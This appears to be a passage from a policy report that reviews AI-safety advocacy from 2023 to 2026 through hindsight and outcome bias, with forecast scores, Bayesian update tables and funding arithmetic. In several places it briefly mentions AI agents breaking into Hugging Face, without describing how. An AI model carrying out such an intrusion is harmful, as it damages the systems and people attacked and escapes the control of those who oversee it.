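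In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have heart surgery that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should affect their ratings, seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

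In another experiment, students rated a man's choice to give up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). Advocates who wait can therefore expect the same unfair treatment as those who act, because people will also judge them by what would have happened if they had acted.

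In a further experiment, students even preferred the worse decision-maker. They learned that another student had drawn a card from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, where half were red, for a second draw. Red cards won money. Switching was sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, which was a reason to stay with the unknown deck. When the student switched by mistake and won both times, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and only one became less willing. When the student switched sensibly and lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

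*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the main finding in a much larger sample. Each of the 692 participants read the heart-surgery case with only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants thought the outcome should not affect their judgement, and even they gave higher ratings after a success.

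Aiyer and colleagues also mention research showing that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn little from it. The 2024 presidential election was fairly close too. Advocates had good reason to change strategy afterwards because they faced a different government, but that did not make their earlier strategy wrong.

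### What could advocates have known in late 2023?

The best protection against both biases is to go back to what people knew and wrote at the time.

Polls for the 2024 presidential race showed Biden and Trump nearly tied, and the presidency had changed party in five of the eight elections from 1992 to 2020. New presidents had also routinely revoked their predecessors' orders. If Trump had a 50% chance of winning, and an 85% chance of revoking Biden's AI order if he won, the chance of losing the order in 2025 was a little over 40%. The 50% and 85% are judgements, but no careful planner could have treated the order as safe.

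Congress had a poor record of regulating technology. It had debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, and a bipartisan bill that cleared a House committee in 2022 never got a floor vote. The main federal law on children's privacy online dated from 1998. Congress did pass a large technology law in 2022, which subsidized computer chip manufacturing but put few new limits on the companies' products.

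Public opinion looked much more favourable. In an April 2023 YouGov survey of more than 20,000 Americans, 46% were concerned about AI causing human extinction and 69% supported a six-month pause in AI development, according to *2024 AI Policy Forecast*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (Allen and Adamson, 2024). But the failed climate bill of 2010 had already shown that wide concern may not produce a law if the issue is a low priority for voters.

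Like TIME, Allen and Adamson warned that the election calendar left Congress little time. In January 2024 they expected "tough timing" for legislation and asked whether AI regulation would remain largely bipartisan. They wrote that parties would have to define their position on AI for the first time in 2024, and that political interest might not last. Allen was well placed to judge because he had testified at one of Schumer's forums in December.

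There were also public signs of resistance abroad. TIME reported that President Macron had warned that the AI Act could stifle European innovation, days after the EU reached its deal on the law. A reader of the news in early 2024 could therefore have expected three of the later setbacks: the revocation of the order, the lack of a federal law and Europe's reconsideration of the AI Act.

### Forecasts that people recorded at the time

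In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in an online post that society was taking AI risk more seriously than many people in the field had assumed it would. He thought there was plenty of demand for regulation even without concern about extinction, so advocates should focus on making rules effective and on problems that others were unlikely to solve, rather than simply raising awareness. He was wary of pause proposals that had no way to tighten or loosen the rules as evidence came in.

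One reader objected that the new policies "did not 'just happen'" but took a huge amount of work by people concerned about AI safety. The reader concluded that these people should do more of what had worked. Another reader predicted that opponents would lobby harder, so regulation would need even more advocates.

A third reader noted that China had started regulating algorithms and AI-generated content even though worries about extinction had less influence there, and that the EU had proposed its AI Act before those worries became widespread. This reader thought that without advocates, Biden would probably still have acted on AI, but his order would have looked more like his earlier, non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt mainly with civil rights.

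Barnett's forecast about demand for regulation has been largely accurate. Most of the chatbot laws and the campaign against data centres owed little to concern about extinction. But that demand alone did not produce rules on frontier AI, which also depended on committed sponsors and specialist advocates. His critics were therefore right about the part of the agenda they cared about most. The later record does not show which side gave better advice, because advocates kept working and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stopped.

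The same discussion included a remark from the Bletchley summit that participants had barely talked about AI agents, perhaps because agents were still too weak for people to imagine their effects. Two and a half years later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Even people thinking hard about catastrophic risk could miss the kind of system that would cause the first major incident.

### Was it better to push early or to wait?

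An illustrative calculation shows why a reasonable advocate could have chosen or rejected the 2023 strategy. Its probabilities are invented, except for the 10% chance of a frontier AI law before the 2024 election, which is roughly what Congress's record would have suggested.

Suppose advocates can push for a law now, with a 0.1 chance of success, or wait. A second policy window opens later with chance *q*. Their chance of success in that window is 0.4 if they waited, but 0.3 if they pushed early and failed, because opponents are better prepared. Advocates who fail can try again here, unlike in the calculation near the start of this report.

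An early push fails nine times in ten, and then succeeds in the second window with chance 0.3*q*. The total chance of success is therefore

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3*q* = 0.1 + 0.27*q* after an early push,
- 0.4*q* after waiting.

The two are equal when 0.1 = 0.13*q*, so pushing early is better if *q* is below about 0.77. If a failed push does more damage and lowers the later chance to 0.2, the total after pushing is 0.1 + 0.18*q*, and the threshold falls to about 0.45.

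| Chance of a second window | Push early, later chance 0.3 | Push early, later chance 0.2 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.4% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% |
| 60% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| 80% | 31.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |

If *q* is zero, pushing is clearly right, as Leicht conceded for the case where 2023 was the only chance. Pushing is also at least as good as not pushing for every value of *q* if a failed attempt leaves the later chance at one in three or higher. The dispute about backlash therefore matters more than the exact chance of a second window. The calculation also treats an early law and a late one as equally valuable. If dangerous systems might arrive in between, an early law is worth more, which favours pushing.

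Failure is the most likely result in every cell of the table. If the chance of a second window is 40%, advocates who push fail about four times in five, and those who wait fail slightly more often. Someone who knew only that no law had passed could hardly tell whether the advocates had pushed or waited, let alone whether they had chosen correctly.

Hindsight can also reverse the answer. Suppose an advocate in 2023 gave a second window a 40% chance and expected a failed push to do the greater damage. On those estimates, pushing was slightly better. Now suppose a second window opens, and knowing this doubles the odds the advocate remembers giving, as knowing the outcome did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment. The advocate then remembers a chance of about 57%, and waiting seems to have been the obvious choice.

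### When are results fair evidence?

Results can still be a good reason to change a probability, as an example from Fischhoff and Beyth shows. An urn contains an unknown mix of red and blue balls, and someone draws one at a time and puts it back. After two red and two blue, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the chance of blue on the following draw should rise above 50%, because the result is evidence about the mix.

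The 2024 election result was little evidence of whether a 50% forecast had been right, since either outcome was compatible with it. But Congress failed to pass a broad AI law in 2023, 2024 and 2025, under two presidents and with different parties controlling the Senate. Anyone who expected Congress to act quickly should have become less confident after each failure. The three failures are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because many of the same senators voted throughout.

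Baron and Hershey also accept that when outsiders do not know what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning. This applies to advocates, who rarely publish what officials told them in private. A funder could reasonably ask for their notes after a failure, but should also ask after successes, because a careless plan can get lucky and people rarely investigate decisions that turned out well.

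People can also learn from results while misremembering their own forecasts. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, describe an earlier study in which people who learned the true values for some objects made better estimates for new objects, but remembered their old estimates as more accurate than they were. So advocates may now be better forecasters than they were in 2023 and still judge their past selves unfairly.

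Hindsight bias can also keep people from correcting a bad theory. Fischhoff points out that someone who finds the past unsurprising has little reason to change the beliefs that failed to predict it. An advocate who says in 2026 that the revocation was inevitable should explain why the 2023 plans did not prepare for it.

### Bad luck or bad judgement?

A fair review of a failed decision would ask the following, and answer the first two parts only from documents written before the result was known:

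1. *Foresight.* Was there good reason at the time to expect this kind of failure?
2. *Alternatives.* Did another option offer better prospects on the odds as they then stood, or would a cheap precaution have limited the damage?
3. *Repetition.* Have similar decisions failed for the same reason?

A failure was the result of bad judgement if the decision-makers had good reason to expect it and passed over an option that looked better at the time. Otherwise it was bad luck. Repeated failures suggest that the decision-makers misunderstand the situation. The first may still have been bad luck, but each further failure makes it harder to defend carrying on unchanged.

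Advocates' support for Executive Order 14110 is the first decision to test. They had good reason to expect that a new president might revoke it. But the main alternative, a statute, was much less likely to pass, and the order left Congress free to pass one. The order had a better than even chance of surviving, which made it worth having and made its loss mostly bad luck. Some of its content survived in later bills.

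Advocates did less well at taking precautions. They could have worked harder to win Republican support for the order's reporting requirement, or to write the new AI Safety Institute into law while both parties still backed parts of the agenda. Allen and Adamson had warned in January 2024 that the order's effectiveness depended on legislation and funding from Congress. Whether failing to do more was bad judgement depends on what Republicans would have accepted in 2024, which researchers could still learn by interviewing their staff.

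Relying on AI companies' voluntary commitments, a central part of many safety researchers' plans in 2024, is harder to defend because the warnings were public. Researchers had already criticised the safety policies that companies described at Bletchley. Allen and Adamson reported concerns that letting companies help to regulate themselves created a conflict of interest. They quoted Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who said that a bank chief who asked Congress for the same freedom would be "laughed out of the room".

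Any company had reason to weaken a promise that its competitors had not made, so people could have foreseen that a pledge to pause might fail without predicting that Anthropic in particular would drop its own. The same failure occurred at other leading developers.

It was reasonable for advocates to ask companies for promises, but a mistake to depend on them. Advocates obtained the promises with little effort, and California and New York later made publishing a safety plan a legal duty. Advocates would have done better to treat the companies' policies as drafts for legislation from the beginning, and to assume that a company might drop any promise to stop when a competitor caught up.

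## What would a well-calibrated update have looked like?

In early 2025, a well-calibrated observer would have moved slightly towards the view that the 2023 surge was an anomaly, and by the end of 2026 they would have moved well away from it. A calibrated person's confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. The most pessimistic observers in early 2025 were right about near-term federal policy, but they paid too little attention to the states and the next Congress.

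### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much new evidence should change a belief. You multiply the probability you gave each explanation before seeing the evidence by the explanation's likelihood, which is the chance that this evidence would appear if the explanation were true. You then divide each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose that in January 2024 someone gave the anomaly reading a probability of 40%, and the baseline and volatile-baseline readings 30% each. They put the chance of the 2025 federal reversal at 0.7 under the anomaly reading, 0.4 under the baseline reading and 0.6 under the volatile-baseline reading. These numbers are all illustrative. Multiplying each reading's probability by the chance of the reversal under it gives 0.28, 0.12 and 0.18, which add up to 0.58. The probability of the anomaly reading therefore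 rises to 0.28 ÷ 0.58, or about 48%.

| Evidence | Likelihoods, in the order of the columns | Anomaly | Baseline | Volatile baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (January 2024) | – | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Federal reversal of 2025 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| State laws and Senate vote of 2025 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| 2026 election | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6% | 26% | 68% |

If 2023 had been an anomaly, activity should have fallen back afterwards, so the state laws and the Senate's 99–1 vote are strong evidence against that reading. The election supports the volatile-baseline reading because the AI issue that moved voters had hardly come up in 2023.

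The reversal moves this person by only eight points, since all three readings allowed for it. To go from 40% to 80% on the anomaly reading, they would have had to think the reversal six times as likely under that reading as under the other two, which is hard to defend. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* includes among its predictions Trump's promise, dated 2 December 2023, to cancel the order on his first day back. From then on, the order's survival depended mostly on a close election.

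### How much do the likelihoods matter?

Someone else could reasonably choose different likelihoods, and the final probabilities would change as follows.

| Change to the example | Anomaly | Baseline | Volatile baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| The reversal is equally likely under every reading | 4% | 35% | 60% |
| The volatile baseline gets 0.3 for the election | 9% | 40% | 51% |
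| The election counts at half strength | 12% | 31% | 57% |
| The anomaly reading gets 0.5 for the state laws and 0.3 for the election, and the volatile baseline gets 0.5 for the election | 35% | 21% | 45% |

The 0.3 in the third row reflects the vagueness of the volatile-baseline reading. Its probabilities for all the possible election results must add up to 1, so if it allows for almost any result, it cannot also have made the actual one very likely.

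Counting the election at half strength, by taking the square roots of its likelihoods, allows for its overlap with the state laws. Bayes' rule lets you multiply in both at full strength only if they are independent once you assume a given reading. Fast AI progress and inaction in Washington probably contributed both to the state laws and to voters' anger, so counting the laws and the election at full strength would count some of the same evidence twice.

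The last row roughly reflects the view a defender of the anomaly reading might take, that the state laws were a delayed reaction to 2023 and the election was about electricity bills. Even on that view, the anomaly reading ends below its starting probability of 40%. With the original likelihoods, someone would have had to start above 91% to still think it more likely than not. The evidence distinguishes much less clearly between the other two readings. The volatile baseline is ahead in every row, but by odds of between 1.3 to 1 and 2.6 to 1.

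All these likelihoods were also assigned after the events, so they are subject to hindsight bias. New York's RAISE Act, for example, was far from certain at the time. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, in the question *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the crowd gave the act a 59% chance after both chambers had passed it, and only 31% a day earlier. It would be safer to have a supporter of each reading choose and record its likelihoods before the event.

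### What did forecasters expect?

Forecasts recorded in advance are a partial remedy, and the Brier score measures their accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Forecasters did well on the executive order but were slower to predict the consequences of its revocation. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) opened in January 2024, and the crowd's final forecast was an 89% chance of revocation or major amendment before November 2028. A week after Trump revoked the order, Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* still showed a 29% chance that AI developers' duty to report would survive until the end of 2025.

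The largest error, made before the election, was expecting too much from Congress. In *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, will_aldred and Lawrence asked Metaculus users whether such a law would pass by 2030. In October 2024 the crowd put the chance at 83%, and a related question gave 54% for a law before 2026. Two months later, Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that lawmakers' high hopes for AI policy "didn't pan out". So even before Trump took office, a careful observer had good reason to expect less from Congress.

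RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* counted only laws with binding rules aimed specifically at AI. In late 2025, the crowd's last forecast was a 1% chance of such a law that year, and Congress passed none. The forecast was easy by then, and it depended on the question's wording. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but according to the question's background, the act does not directly regulate AI systems.

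| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked or materially amended | 89%, last forecast | Yes | 0.01 |
| Reporting duty survives to the end of 2025 | 29%, January 2025 | No | 0.09 |
| AI cybersecurity law before 2026 | 54%, October 2024 | No | 0.29 |
| Binding federal AI law before 2026 | 1%, last forecast | No | 0.00 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by 7 February 2026 | 59%, after the legislature passed it | Yes | 0.17 |

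Longer-range forecasts moved less. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory* showed an 85% chance of a cybersecurity law by 2030, almost the same as before the 2024 election. The crowd's forecast for that page's own question, whether evaluations would be mandatory by 2035, had fallen from 60% to 45%. The crowd put the chance that the federal government would require safety checks by January 2029 at 35% in August 2025 (Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025)), 25% that November (Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025)) and 35% again in June 2026.

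These forecasters changed their minds more about when rules would come than about whether they would. That seems about right, given that the reversal had one main cause with an end date. But the questions are still open, so nobody can score the forecasts yet, and each question had fewer than 200 forecasters.

People who follow AI closely also tend to expect too much public interest in it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey were about right on benchmarks but overestimated AI's public salience. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants as fairly junior people who thought an AI catastrophe was quite likely. Metaculus users may share the tendency. In August 2025 they expected 19.3% of Americans to name AI or computer technology as the most important problem in January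 2028 (Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025)). By July 2026 they had lowered their forecast to 11.7% (Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*), although AI was becoming an election issue. The figure in Gallup's December 2025 poll was about 1%.

### Were existing strategies obsolete?

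In early 2025 a post on an effective altruism forum argued that recent events, including Trump's victory, faster AI progress and the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek, had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. The author thought that working with Britain and the EU, pursuing a national law like SB 1047 and appealing to the American left had all become less promising, at least in the near term. The post recommended public communication, jobs at leading AI companies and contacts with the new administration.

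The post's near-term judgements hold up fairly well. Congress passed no frontier law in 2025, and the EU did start to ease its rules. But the post did not discuss state frontier laws, which California and New York both enacted that year. It gave Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate. They won both, for Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.64. The Senate result alone does not show poor calibration, since events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. The post sensibly warned advocates not to alienate the left in case Democrats returned to power.

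Another forum writer wrote more bluntly that AI governance had looked promising in 2023 but looked "bleak" after the 2025 Paris summit. A commenter replied that this was an overstatement. The commenter agreed that the outlook was bleak for national regulation in the United States and for strong safety agreements that included both the United States and China, but argued that improving AI companies' policies and preparing for warning shots (incidents that reveal a danger before a catastrophe) could still be worthwhile.

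The reply was the better update because it lowered expectations only where the evidence had changed. Its emphasis on preparing for incidents was right, given the attack on Hugging Face the following year. But its view of company policies was too optimistic, since Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause. Like the gloomier post, it also left out the states.

### Was Leicht right about deadlock?

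Leicht's forecast from early 2026 is the most detailed of these updates. He expected one more push for preemption, then deadlock in Congress and lawsuits over Trump's order until the midterms. After that, he expected a brief policy window, then political chaos once the presidential primaries began around late 2027.

Leicht was right about Congress. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. He was also right that a push for preemption would come. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the bipartisan House draft that proposed it in June. Leicht had expected supporters to attach preemption to a child-safety bill, but they attached it to frontier safety. According to LawAI,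 Republican Jay Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and Lori Trahan said the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him. Leicht had focused mainly on donors and party tactics rather than on how a new AI system might influence legislators.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, have moved toward Leicht's view. Their odds on *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026. Leicht told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) in December 2025 that Trump's order could either push Congress to act or harden opposition from those happy to wait for the midterms. Events since then look more like the second outcome.

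Leicht was less accurate about the executive branch. He expected "not much else" in policy before the midterms, but the White House restricted a frontier model, set up voluntary reviews and signed an accord with AI companies. None of these steps bound developers to general safety rules, though they came close. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the June order more than a week earlier. In May, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* had put the chance of a binding safety requirement in 2026 at 26%, so deadlock was likely but not certain.

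Leicht correctly expected Alex Bores to lose his primary and the results to be hard to interpret. He also predicted that concern about AI would show up in polls under other issues, such as jobs or the environment, which fits how voters responded to data centres.

Nobody can yet judge Leicht's forecast of a policy window. He thought Trump would probably sign a bill that got through Congress, because a veto would hurt Vance's chances of becoming president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation, which his employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, also wants. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may fail before the 2028 election and gives children's online safety and chip export controls the best odds. It also considers preemption by Congress, which Leicht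 thought a compromise might include, far less likely now. Leicht gave no probabilities, so even in 2028 his forecast can be judged only roughly.

### Why funding need not follow beliefs in proportion

A funder who raised their probability that the 2023 surge was an anomaly from 40% to 48% in early 2025 had no reason to move 8% of the budget out of policy work. A change in belief justifies moving money only if it changes which work does the most good.

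Suppose a dollar spent on preparing policy does 3 units of good under the anomaly reading and 6 under either of the others, while a dollar spent on technical research does 4 under all three (these numbers are also invented). At a 40% chance of the anomaly reading, policy preparation does an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8 units of good. At 48% the average is about 4.6, and at 6% it is about 5.8, so policy preparation does more good than research in all three cases. Research does more good only if the chance of the anomaly reading is above 67%, so none of the updates in the worked example would change the choice.

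In practice a funder would still support both areas, because the best projects in each get funded first and the next dollar does less good. Near the break-even point, a small change in belief could justify moving some money. But moving money out of policy can be hard to reverse, since organisations that lay off policy staff in February may not be able to rehire them in November. And if other funders have already left, good policy projects are short of money, so continuing to fund them does more good.

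The timing of the next policy window can matter more than any of the three probabilities. In the worked example, the 2026 election lowers the probability of the baseline reading from 34% to 26%, but it also means the next policy window is only months away. A funder could sensibly spend much more on policy in 2027 while being less confident that the 2023 agenda will return.

### Which preparations pay under every reading?

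Draft laws stay useful for years with little upkeep. States can use them even if national attention fades, and Congress can start from them if it returns. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four measures that recur in state bills and foreign rules for frontier developers, including a safety plan that developers must keep up to date. It also finds that modest bills close to industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed, so drafters should probably prepare a modest version as well as the one they want.

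Drafts also need to fit whatever subject voters care about when a chance to legislate arises. Leicht warns that negotiators may drop a frontier rule that is merely added to a popular bill. He suggests designing the two together, for example by responding to concern about child safety with tests for deception and flattery in AI models. Those tests would also be useful for frontier safety. This kind of work matters most if the volatile-baseline reading is right.

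Expertise is useful even if Congress passes no laws. Committees can hold hearings without the president's consent, and Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that Congress can also investigate agencies and decide what to fund. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Somebody will need the expertise to understand any reports and ask the right follow-up questions.

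Durable institutions are harder to get but can outlast a hostile government. The former US AI Safety Institute now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how its mission has changed and whether it still has the capacity and independence to do its work. A funder cannot settle either question but can train people such an institute could hire.

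All three preparations are least useful if the 2023 surge was an anomaly, because many drafts would then stay unused. They are still a safer choice than a campaign for one particular bill, which would be of little use if the opportunity to legislate disappears or arises on another subject.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

In mid-2026 another forum post argued that a lack of political will, not a lack of research, was holding back AI safety. The author, who runs a think tank that tries to build political will, told readers to discount the argument for that reason.

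The main argument is that governments and companies do not apply the safety measures they already know about. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA is still not mandatory, even though it is cheap, experts have recommended it for years, and Trump's AI Action Plan mentions it. The post estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and favors equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher.

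That ratio is weak evidence on whether the next person should be an advocate. One more advocate might add nothing if lawmakers are already hearing the same message, though the author replies that lawmakers need to hear it repeatedly from independent people. The post also says that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months. If "a handful" means five, reaching 40 takes three doublings, or about one every 14 months over that period, so the 5.5-month rate can hold for only part of it.

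The post answers several objections:

- Early laws could lock in a bad approach. The author thinks the risk from AI is high enough to make delay worse, so this dispute is largely about the size of the risk.
- Raising alarm without a concrete proposal can encourage people to race or to start new AI companies. The author partly agrees but says advocates now have specific demands.
- Advocates may lose their place in technical and diplomatic meetings. The author concedes this and suggests that some organisations work inside institutions while others campaign outside.
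- Political will may rise by itself after a crisis, so the real obstacle will be verification, meaning ways to check that countries keep an agreement. The author replies that a crisis leads to rules only if people have prepared officials to understand it.

The attack on Hugging Face soon tested that last reply. It prompted a Senate investigation and new bills, so attention rose without years of briefings for every lawmaker. But by December 2026 Congress had passed no binding safety law, which fits the author's view that an incident alone is not enough.

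Whether political will is the bottleneck depends on the measure. The FRONTIER Act has been drafted but lacks Republican votes in the Senate, so the author is probably right about that bill. But for independent audits, political will would not quickly end the shortage of auditors that Brundage described.
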